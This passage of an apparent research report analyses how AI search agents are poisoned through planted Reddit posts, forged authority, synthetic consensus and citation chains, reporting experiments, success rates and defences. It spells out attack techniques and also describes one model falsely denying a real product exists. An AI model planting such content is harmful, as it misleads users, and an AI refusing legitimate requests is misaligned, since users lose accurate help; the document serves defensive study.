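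A narrower fix is to keep separate track records for votes that a site is phishing and votes that it is harmless. An account that had correctly identified 98 phishing sites would then have no extra weight when it called a site harmless. But voters rejected only 5,295 reports in the 2007 data, so honest users would also have had few chances to earn that weight. It might then have taken longer for enough trusted voters to clear a legitimate bank reported by mistake.

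## Covert Reddit posts written for AI search, and the Cornell Tech experiment

Reddit users vote on posts and comments, much as PhishTank's volunteers voted on websites. AI assistants often cite the resulting discussions, so companies have begun to plant recommendations there. In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and self-experimentation, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that sellers were using the community to influence AI search engines. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved drugs, but companies also sell others that nobody has formally tested in people.

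### Peptide sellers on r/biohackers

Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators imposed the ban after trying many ways to address the problem with Reddit's own tools. Users can still discuss the products in weekly threads. Koebler writes that using bots, sockpuppets and people paid to promote brands has become a core strategy of generative engine optimization firms.

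PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that one moderator did not much mind ordinary word of mouth, even from people connected to a brand, but worried more about threads that an agency had planned from the start. In such a thread, someone asks a broad question that everybody has an opinion on, and many honest users answer. The agency's accounts then mention the brand once the thread is popular enough for AI systems to pick up.

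Most people in such a thread are genuine, unlike those on the imitation Reddit pages, so an assistant that checked whether the participants were independent would find that most were. But the genuine participants were answering a different question and never vouched for the product. The thread's popularity therefore adds nothing to the evidence for a brand that only one or two accounts recommend.

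The accounts are hard to recognize because their operators first "warm them up" by posting on unrelated subjects until each account has an ordinary history. Checking an account's history therefore helps little, as with the stolen accounts on GitHub. Some campaigns pay real people to post. A paid person with one account is not a sockpuppet, but ten such people still give an assistant only the company's opinion.

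In June the moderators gave 404 Media an example for its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After others had commented, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. A moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

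That belief is plausible, but volunteer moderators have to judge from the outside because they can't see the network addresses behind accounts. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs reports that one moderator described the work as "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent people. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes a comment that is hard to judge. A user in a skincare community had asked about a particular spray, and someone replied that they had not tried it but liked a similar one from another company, as honest users often do.

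### What marketing firms claim

Some firms advertise the service openly. RedRover's home page offered "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts", which suggests that software writes much of the material. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) quotes Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM tries to get its clients cited in AI answers. She said ChatGPT had cited some of ReachLLM's Reddit posts within a day of their being posted. Reddit later removed some of them, and she responded by continuing to publish new ones.

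Ahmed also said that some clients in niche industries had been cited after they created and began moderating their own subreddits (Reddit's topic communities). A company that moderates the community where it promotes itself can delete other users' warnings, and the community still has a real Reddit address.

These are sales claims, and a citation is a weaker result than a recommendation. The moderators' evidence covers what companies posted, but not what chatbots then told people.

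### Reddit's response in July 2026

On 6 July Reddit announced that its automated systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the company also said the systems revoked close to 2 million fake votes and blocked 23 million views of spam a day. Fake votes can affect what AI systems read, because votes help decide which comments appear near the top of a thread and some AI systems read only the beginning of a long page.

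All of these figures come from Reddit and cover only what its systems caught. The Star reports that Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than to a meaningful increase in spam. Reddit also said that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. The Star and Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* report this as a drop from a year earlier, but Engadget reports it as a drop from the previous three months. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had already given the figures for votes and blocked views in June, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026).

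Reddit now examines accounts as people create them, and uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour among those that get through. It also asks accounts that appear automated to prove that a human runs them. That should hinder cheap bots, but a paid person can easily pass the test. Volunteer community moderators still made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

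### How the experiment worked

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tried to measure how often a planted comment changes an AI system's answer. They tested STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source agents that write reports with citations. All three got Google results through the same commercial service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind current ones.

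The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrency and cancelling an internet contract. They started with one to three questions per topic, and GPT-5.1 rephrased each one ten times.

The researchers first ran the agents on unaltered search results and noted which user-editable page came up most often for each agent and topic. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a promotion of about 13 words for a product or service that did not exist. When an agent's search returned the chosen page, the researchers' software intercepted the result and added the promotion before the agent read it. Otherwise, the agent received unaltered results. The researchers never posted anything on the live web because they considered that unethical.

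In the main test, the agents read only snippets, the roughly 25 words that a search engine displays under each result, because Reddit blocks the simple method these agents use to fetch whole pages. The promotion therefore made up about a third of what an agent read from the altered page.

Zhang and colleagues recorded three events for each report:

- Exposure (E): a search returned an altered page to the agent.
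- Citation (C): the finished report cited an altered page.
- Mention (M): the finished report named the fictional product.

A report can cite the page without naming the product. Only exposed reports named a product, so the overall chance of a mention is Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E), where Pr(E) is the chance of exposure and Pr(M | E) is the chance of a mention among exposed reports. For Co-STORM with one altered page, Pr(M) is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307.

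### What the altered pages changed

The researchers also tried altering the three most frequent pages instead of one.

| Agent | Altered pages | Exposure | Citation | Mention, all reports | Mention, exposed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
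| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |

With one altered page, between 22% and 37% of all reports named the fictional product. Among exposed reports, the range was 38% to 51%. The paper's abstract describes this second range as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but the results table shows that it is the share of exposed reports that mentioned the product. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* describes the range correctly.

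The overall rates also need some caution, because several of the percentages don't match any whole number of reports out of 176 and so must be based on a different total. The researchers may have left out questions for which no suitable page existed, in which case the rate across all 176 would be somewhat lower.

The agents differed mainly in how they chose what to keep. Co-STORM saved every snippet to its notes, so exposure always led to a citation. OmniThink kept only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which removed some of the planted text. The filter doesn't check whether a passage is honest, so a promotion that closely matches the subject can still pass.

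Altering three pages raised the mention rate because the agent was more likely to find at least one altered page and, when it did, its report was more likely to name the product. Finding altered pages more often would by itself have raised STORM's mention rate from 37.1% to about 42.5%, more than half of the total increase. It accounts for only about 3 points of Co-STORM's 10-point increase. The rest could be because GPT-4o-mini gave repeated claims more weight or because a second copy survived when the agent discarded the first, and the experiment can't separate the two.

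Planting the promotion throughout a subreddit did not reliably work better than planting it on three pages. STORM's overall mention rate rose to 51.4%, but Co-STORM's stayed about the same, and OmniThink's fell to 20% even though its exposure reached 86%.

A mention is also weaker than an endorsement, which the attack success rate normally requires. In one report, the agent described a fictional cryptocurrency as an emerging option alongside several real ones. Some readers would try it anyway, but the figures don't measure how many reports strongly recommended a product.

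### Antivirus software and other topics

Of the 11 topics, antivirus software is the closest to the security analyst's question about a file-conversion tool. With one altered page, the fictional antivirus program appeared in 50% of exposed reports from Co-STORM, 60% from STORM and 20% from OmniThink. There were only 11 antivirus questions. If each produced one report, these percentages represent at most five, six and two reports, so the ranking of the agents could easily be due to chance.

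A fictional antivirus program is worrying because users give such programs wide access to their computers. The experiment's questions asked for the best program, but the analyst already has a tool in mind, so her assistant would search for it by name. If the tool is obscure, most pages that name it may come from its developer, and exposure could be much higher than in this experiment. But a direct question about safety might make the model more careful.

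Results varied widely by topic. A fictional roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the agent, and a fictional cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one more towing service fits naturally into a list, whereas the model treats an unknown currency as suspect. They did not test this explanation.

Triedman told 404 Media that language models often treat a text's similarity to the question as a sign of accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave much the same explanation for ChatGPT's recommendation of the fake Solana interface. The new experiment made this easier for the attacker, because GPT-4o-mini was given 80% of a topic's questions before it wrote the promotion, while a real operator would have to guess them.

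### Whole pages instead of snippets

In the snippet test, the researchers assumed that the planted comment would appear in the few words that the search engine displays. On the live web, the engine may display other words. The researchers therefore also tested agents on full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a promotion of about 130 words at the end. They altered three pages per topic.

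| Agent | Mention among exposed reports, snippets | Mention among exposed reports, full threads |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% |

The rates fell by 9 to 12 points. Zhang and colleagues describe a smaller effect, but they compare full threads on three pages with snippets on only one. The rates were still high given that the planted text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. The abstract attributes this result to altering a whole subreddit, although the test used three pages.

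Neither test included moderation. On the live web, a planted comment must also stay online long enough for search engines to index it before it can produce a mention. If moderators removed half of such comments before they were indexed, Co-STORM's overall rate with one altered page would fall from about 31% to 15%. Ahmed's claim that ChatGPT cited some posts within a day suggests that moderators would sometimes have to act within a day.

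### Why many searches found the same pages

Even an agent that runs dozens of searches may be exposed to a single planted comment. STORM collected an average of 28 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink about 6. Eight platforms for user-generated content supplied between 17% and 23% of these pages, and more than half of that share came from Reddit.

The researchers measured a page's recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieved it. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether to buy a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner, a recurrence of 100%. In STORM, 163 editable pages came up for at least two questions in the same topic.

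The same popular threads keep appearing because an agent rewords its searches but sends them all to the same search engine and asks about the same subject. Finding a page again adds no support for its claims.

Extra searches can even increase the risk, because each one is another chance to retrieve the altered page. STORM collected the most pages and had the highest exposure, but three agents are too few to show that collecting more pages increased exposure, especially since the agents also process text differently. Using a second agent as a check would not have helped much either, because 37 of the 54 editable pages that recurred in Co-STORM also recurred in STORM.

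Some of this overlap comes from the design of the experiment, because rephrasings of one question tend to lead to the same pages. For a follow-up test with more varied questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements and similar substances, removed near-duplicates, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that did not exist. Exposure fell to 21.5%, but 46.5% of exposed reports still named the compound. Overall, 10% of reports named it, about a third of the rate in the first test.

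The rate is lower almost entirely because the model read the comment less often. Varied questions make it harder for one comment to reach many users, but they don't make the model less likely to be influenced by the comment once it has read it. The follow-up also concerned substances with little authoritative evidence. In the first test, the agents almost never retrieved an altered page on ordinary muscle-building or weight-loss supplements, probably because they found health websites instead. An unfamiliar file-conversion tool is more like the obscure compounds, since few experts are likely to have written about it.

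According to the paper, the supplement community r/biohackers introduced its new rules after the study was first publicized. That order is doubtful, because the moderators announced their ban in late May and 404 Media's article on the study appeared on 15 June. The moderators cited AI search engines' use of Reddit and a surge of interest in peptides as their reasons.

### OpenAI's and Google's systems

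The researchers gave the same 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. They could not intercept these commercial systems' searches, so they only tallied which pages the systems cited.

| System | Total citations | Citations of user-generated content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 748 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 5,157 | 623 | 12.1% |

OpenAI's system cited far less user-generated content, but it may have read pages that it did not cite. Gemini cited some editable pages repeatedly, including a YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract (19 times). The paper describes this as a sign that Gemini is also vulnerable. The citation counts show that Gemini relies on pages an attacker could edit, but not whether it would repeat a planted claim, because it uses a different model and may check its sources better.

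Such counts can also go out of date quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT Search averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August 2026 and dropped to 0.52% by mid-August. The figures come from Promptwatch, a company that tracks citations for marketers, which could not rule out a fault in its data. Citations of Reddit fell by only 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode.

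If the drop is real, marketers who paid for Reddit posts to reach ChatGPT users lost most of that access within weeks. But other sites must have gained the share Reddit lost, and outsiders can publish on some of those too.

### Blocking user-generated content

The simplest defence is to keep the agent away from sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from eight such sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. This necessarily stops the attack, since all the altered pages were on those sites.

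Blocking pages had a small measured effect on the reports. Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. Source diversity, measured by how much the sources' texts differed, fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

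The researchers nevertheless state in the abstract that blocking lowers the quality of reports. They argue that neither measure is sensitive enough, because the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and the diversity score may miss what first-person experience adds. This criticism is fair, but it leaves the actual effect on quality unknown. A better test would use questions whose correct answers appear mainly in user discussions, and count how many the agent gets wrong when those discussions are blocked.

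If an assistant ignored all anonymous posts, the main loss for questions about dangerous software could be warnings, like the one a user posted in a malicious GitHub repository with bought stars. The assistant could ignore only anonymous praise and still read complaints, but competitors could then plant complaints about legitimate products.

The list of eight sites also omits Stack Overflow and GitHub, so it would have removed only one of the three posts that reassured the analyst and would have missed the answers recommending pytoileur. A longer list would help, but many companies run forums on their own websites, such as the Comcast forum cited in several of the example reports, and blocking every site that allows comments would remove much of the web.

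### Filtering what the agent reads and writes

A more selective defence is to remove only the retrieved texts that look suspicious. A common filter uses perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Some older attacks used strings of odd words that would score high. The researchers compared 300 altered snippets with 300 honest ones, and the altered snippets scored slightly lower because a language model had written the promotions, making them more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments. Filtering out high-perplexity text would therefore have tended to remove honest users' posts rather than the promotions.

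Reversing the filter would not solve the problem. Given one altered and one honest snippet, the best of the three fluency measures would identify the altered one about two times in three. At that rate, a search agent that reads thousands of honest snippets would wrongly discard many of them.

Asking a language model to judge each snippet might work better. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add just 7% to 11% to the agents' model calls if they checked only user-generated content, but 33% to 61% if they checked everything. They give no figures for how accurately the model would recognize planted text, so it is too early to dismiss this defence.

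In the last test, the researchers compared each successfully manipulated report with the one the same agent had written for the same question without planted text. These pairs were more alike than unaltered reports on different questions within the same topic. This is expected, since answers to the same question should resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Comparing two unaltered reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. In any case, a real assistant would not have a clean report for comparison.

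Zhang told 404 Media that it is hard to distinguish a planted comment from a real one by its content. That is probably right for a single short recommendation, but an assistant can also check whether other sources mention the product. In the one-page test, the fictional product appeared on only one of the web pages the agent could see. A rule requiring a second source would have stopped every mention, though it would also have excluded some good small products. The three-page test suggests how an operator would respond to such a rule, and *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* examines a harder case, in which different kinds of sources agree.

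## The SearchGEO experiment: planted agreement across several kinds of source

Requiring a second source protects an assistant only if the two sources have different authors. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tests what happens when the sources share an author. Its test system, SearchGEO, gives a search agent three planted pages of different types that recommend the same invented product, much like the three agreeing posts on three sites in the analyst's case.

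### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. The IT questions covered VPNs, password managers, antivirus software and encrypted storage. For each question, they prepared a reference answer and invented a brand for the attacker to promote. They replaced any name that turned out to belong to a real product, because a model might have rejected it from memory.

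The agents searched through a proxy, a program between them and Google. It held copies of real Google results, ten per search, and could replace the first result or the first three with planted pages. An agent's first search always returned the prepared results for its question, whatever words the agent used. Later searches could also return planted pages if they stayed close to the original subject. Other searches went to live Google and returned no planted pages.

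GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, using real search results as examples, and human reviewers then removed telltale signs such as repeated phrases and bylines. Thirteen models answered every question once with unaltered results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 308 answers per model. With unaltered results, no model recommended an invented brand.

| Attack | What the agent received | Average success |
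|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A normal page with invisible text telling the agent to recommend the product | 0.3% |
| Hidden evidence | The same page with invisible text praising the product | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A search snippet praising the product, above a page that never mentions it | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page from an apparent institution or expert | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different types that agree without citing one another | 24.8% |
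| Citation chain | An authoritative page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

The paper treats the two kinds of hidden text as variants of one mode, so it counts five modes in all.

Direct orders to the agent almost never worked. Gemini 3 Flash followed hidden instructions in 2.3% of cases but recommended the product in 18.2% when the same hidden text was presented as evidence. Models trained to ignore commands in web pages can still rely on false claims there. Planted agreement consists entirely of such claims.

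### Synthetic consensus and the citation chain

In synthetic consensus, the agent typically received an institutional page, a news item and a forum thread. Nothing on the pages linked them, so they looked like three independent opinions.

| Model | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
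| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
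| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Each percentage comes from 44 questions, so one question changes the result by 2.3 points. The order of neighbouring models in the table means little, but the gap between the first and last models is far too large to be chance.

The citation chain did at least as well as synthetic consensus on 11 of the 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, where consensus did better by one question and three questions respectively. The chain should have been less convincing than consensus, because anyone who reads the forum post can see that its author relied on the other two pages, and that the chain therefore consists of one finding and two repetitions of it.

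The researchers suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they will recommend an unfamiliar product. The experiment can't confirm this because the synthetic consensus often included an institutional page. Authority alone was weaker, with one forged institution or expert succeeding only 14% of the time on average.

Consumer IT, the subject closest to the analyst's, was among the worst affected. Across all 13 models, synthetic consensus succeeded in 38.5% of IT cases and the citation chain in 65.7%, compared with 8.4% and 23.1% for health. Health questions have more official guidance, which the models may have weighed against the planted pages.

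Some answers moved towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. An AI judge scored this movement from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a shift when the score was at least 0.3 higher than for the model's unaltered answer. This happened in 8.8% of the failed consensus attacks and 15% of the failed citation chains. The rate was 2.5% for hidden instructions, which hardly influenced the models, so roughly that much is probably ordinary variation between answers.

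### Distinct sources and copies

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of the most easily misled models, with different numbers of planted pages. Synthetic consensus succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Showing the agent two or three copies of one institutional page worked hardly better than showing it once. The copies pushed out as many genuine results as the distinct pages did, so the loss of genuine results can't explain why distinct pages worked better.

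Gemini therefore gave less weight to visible repetition, unlike most of the human readers Yousif and colleagues studied. Filtering out duplicate pages would have helped little. The attack succeeded because the three pages had different addresses, styles and supposed authors.

Gemini may not have been counting agreement. Suppose each distinct page had a 39% chance of persuading the model, whatever the other pages said. Two pages would then succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.61²), and three would succeed 77% of the time (1 − 0.61³). The measured figures were 55% and 77%, which fit this explanation about as well as they fit a model that becomes more confident when sources agree. Testing each of the three pages alone would help show which explanation is right. The operator gains from adding a page in either case, but an assistant that is easily persuaded by individual pages needs a different remedy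 from one that counts how many sources agree.

The pages also differed in type, so the result doesn't show whether three forum threads would work as well as a thread, a news item and an institutional page. Their position in the search results mattered less. Three consensus pages succeeded 77% of the time at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, and the differences were not statistically significant. The main experiment also placed them at the top and got 73%, which gives an idea of how much the figures vary between runs.

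### How the resistant models differed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both resisted almost every attack, but apparently in different ways. Claude often flagged some results as possibly coordinated, then answered from the others. It searched more than once in 95% of cases, compared with 19% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers infer that GPT-5.4-mini relied on what it had learned in training.

The number of searches only weakly supports that inference. MiniMax M2.7 searched less than GPT-5.4-mini, and attackers succeeded against it 17.4% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, nearly five times per question, and still recommended the planted product in 9.1% of attack cases. A better test of prior knowledge is to ask about something the model knows little about.

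Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much. For the IT questions, the researchers had each model rate how credible its own answers were. When the models had been misled, they rated their answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate judge that had no information about the attack rated the same answers 0.30.

### Recommending agent skills

The researchers ran such a test with agent skills, which are add-ons that let an AI agent do a new kind of task. Recommending a skill is riskier than recommending a VPN because the answer can include a command that installs the skill. The planted pages promoted nonexistent skills for tasks such as running payroll or trading. The test covered three systems: OpenClaw, Anthropic's Skills and Hermes Agent.

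| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an invented skill, synthetic consensus, three systems | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Accepted an invented skill, all five modes, OpenClaw only | 0 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Rejected OpenClaw or its skills, unaltered results | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not reported |

GPT-5.4-mini went from resisting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything. This supports the idea that prior knowledge had protected it, since it would know the established VPN companies but probably few agent skills. A model's good record on well-known kinds of product may therefore be a poor guide to how it would answer the analyst, whose tool is obscure.

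Agreement wasn't necessary, however. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented OpenClaw skill in all four trials of every other mode, including those with only one planted result. A single source may be enough when a model has no other information about a product.

### False rejection

Claude accepted no invented skill, but it also gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions when the search results were unaltered. In eight of its answers, it denied that OpenClaw, a real product, existed or that one of its skills could be used. The paper uses the term "false rejection" for dismissing something legitimate as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered the same ten questions sensibly.

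Claude's perfect score on OpenClaw therefore doesn't show that it recognized the planted pages, because it would probably have refused anyway. Some caution was reasonable because criminals have distributed malware disguised as OpenClaw installers. But telling users that a real product doesn't exist misinforms them, and they may stop trusting the assistant's warnings.

The stakes of the task seem to have influenced Claude. The researchers changed four of the tasks so the agent would only read information, for example by summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped denying the product, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also made no false rejections on three questions about Hermes Agent and eight about ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be largely confined to OpenClaw.

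Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1,000 people ask about OpenClaw skills, planted pages appear in the search results for ten of them, and the rates from this small test hold. GPT-5.4-mini would recommend about ten fake skills. Claude would recommend none but would wrongly reject the product for about 792 of the other 990 people. The caution is worthwhile only if one bad installation does more harm than 79 false rejections. That could easily be true of a skill with access to a company's payroll, but not of one that changes the colour of a menu.

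An attack success rate alone does not measure this cost. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a measure that partly does. Its benchmark places one manipulated document among nine honest ones and also records how much of the honest evidence the model still uses, which shows when a defence works by distrusting everything.

### A prompt that asks for independent sources

SearchGEO tested a written defence on three of the more vulnerable models. The agent's instructions were to rank sources by quality, treat web content as possibly hostile, and accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it.

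| Model | Consensus, no defence | Consensus, with defence | Chain, no defence | Chain, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 54.5% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.1% | 13.6% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.5% | 6.8% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The prompt helped considerably against synthetic consensus, which is slightly surprising because three pages of different types appear to satisfy its main requirement. Its other instructions may have produced most of the improvement, but the researchers did not test them separately. On Gemini, the prompt made no real difference to the citation chain.

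The software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard setup, the success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The same setup made DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 safer. Nobody knows which part of OpenClaw caused these changes, so a company would have to test its own combination of model and software.

Earlier work found less benefit from warnings. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to the end of genuine search results in 300 cases and tested 17 models. Reminding the models that websites may be unreliable was largely ineffective. Filtering the results with GPT-4.1-mini beforehand roughly halved the bad pages' success rate, although the filter caught only 44% of them. So this model relied on bad pages when answering questions, even though it could often recognize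 them when that was its only task.

Dong and colleagues also found that extra searches helped when they brought in clean evidence. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers about 74% of the time when it could choose how many searches to run, up to nine. When it had to run all nine, the rate fell to 37%. However, the bad page appeared only in the first search, and an operator with pages on several sites could reach later searches too. The rates are also high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

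The SearchGEO researchers conclude that an assistant needs to track where claims come from and check whether its sources are independent, but they did not test this defence. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that labels the source of what an agent reads. It preserved the quality of the reports, but attackers could evade it by spreading their bait across several sites.

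### Forced placement and the AI judge

SearchGEO measures what happens after an operator has gotten planted pages to rank highly in search results. In the consensus attack, the planted pages took the top three places for every question, which few operators could achieve. If an operator did so for one question in five, Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate would fall from 73% to about 15%.

Several planted pages can reach real assistants, though. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published many fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Because the investigation didn't compare one planted page with many, it can't show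 how much the agreement between pages contributed to those recommendations.

SearchGEO's scoring also has a weakness. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer recommended the product, although it had also written the planted pages and was one of the models being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 rechecked the verdicts on a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's own answers and agreed with all of them. But GPT-5.4-mini had been misled in only two of its 264 attack cases, so nearly all the answers the sample could draw on were easy to judge.

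A second check has the same problem. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite some of the planted pages, then tested them on GPT-5.4-mini, and at most one result changed. GPT-5.4-mini resists almost everything, so this check can't show whether different writing would have changed the results for Gemini or DeepSeek.

### Later models

The experiment by Bi and colleagues included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, though the leading companies have since released stronger ones. The models answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones. At the first level, the planted pages contained only the claim that an invented brand was good. At the second, the claim appeared in ordinary guides and reviews. At the third, the pages added apparent corroboration such as ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback.

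| Model | Direct claim | Apparent corroboration | Apparent corroboration, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 43.4% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

These are the shares of exposed answers that recommended an invented brand. Apparent corroboration raised the average by about 8 points, much less than SearchGEO's third source added on Gemini 3 Flash. The two results don't conflict, because SearchGEO changed how many distinct pages agreed, while this experiment kept the number of planted pages fixed and changed how well supported each page looked.

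Claude Opus 4.8 recommended invented brands in about half of the exposed cases. It is a newer model from the same company as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose figure was zero in a different test. The two tests used different questions, pages and search tools, so the results don't show that Claude became worse. But resistance in one test isn't enough to conclude that a model, or a company's models in general, will resist planted agreement elsewhere.

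With the cautious prompt, the share of exposed cases in which an agent sought and read new, independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2% to 17%, but this extra checking had limited effect. That share was the same at all three levels with the prompt, yet the overall rate of bad recommendations rose from 28.6% at the first level to 38.6% at the third. Agents first accepted a brand and then checked it in only 23 cases, too few to establish why checking became less effective.

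The cautious prompt had drawbacks, but perhaps smaller ones than Bi and colleagues suggest. It increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter on average, and by half for Claude Opus 4.8. Under attack, it also lowered the usefulness score of all ten models, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. However, the judge that gave this score was not told which brands were fake, and without the cautious prompt, every model scored higher under attack than with clean results. The judge may have given higher scores to confident recommendations, including false ones. With clean results, the prompt left the average score unchanged at 1.42, so it did not cause the general loss of usefulness that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed with OpenClaw.

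### Verdicts on files and domains

None of these experiments asked an assistant whether a particular file or website was safe. SearchGEO's antivirus questions asked for recommendations, and its invented skills contained no code to examine. No published experiment appears to have given a security assistant planted agreement about a named domain or program and scored its verdict. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on AI search and defences against them, and found none that ran a complete poisoning test on a commercial deep-research product.

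The closest test of a security verdict involves no web search. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) asked five openly available models whether domain names that imitated well-known brands should raise an alert. Some names contained a claim such as "not-phishing", while others contained a harmless phrase of the same length as a control. In one setting, the claims reduced Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate by 45 percentage points, even though the model had been given the brand's real address for comparison.

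The effect depended heavily on the model and the wording. Claims of this kind never reduced the alerts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by more than 7 points. Without the real address, words such as "official" increased Llama's alerts by 66 points compared with similar harmless words. Chiba and colleagues tested only claims made within a domain name, so their results can't show what several apparently independent posts would add. The results do show that some models treat an attacker's own assurance as evidence even when the task is to detect attackers. *MalURLBench* (2026) tests whether web agents accept disguised malicious addresses, also without planted agreement.

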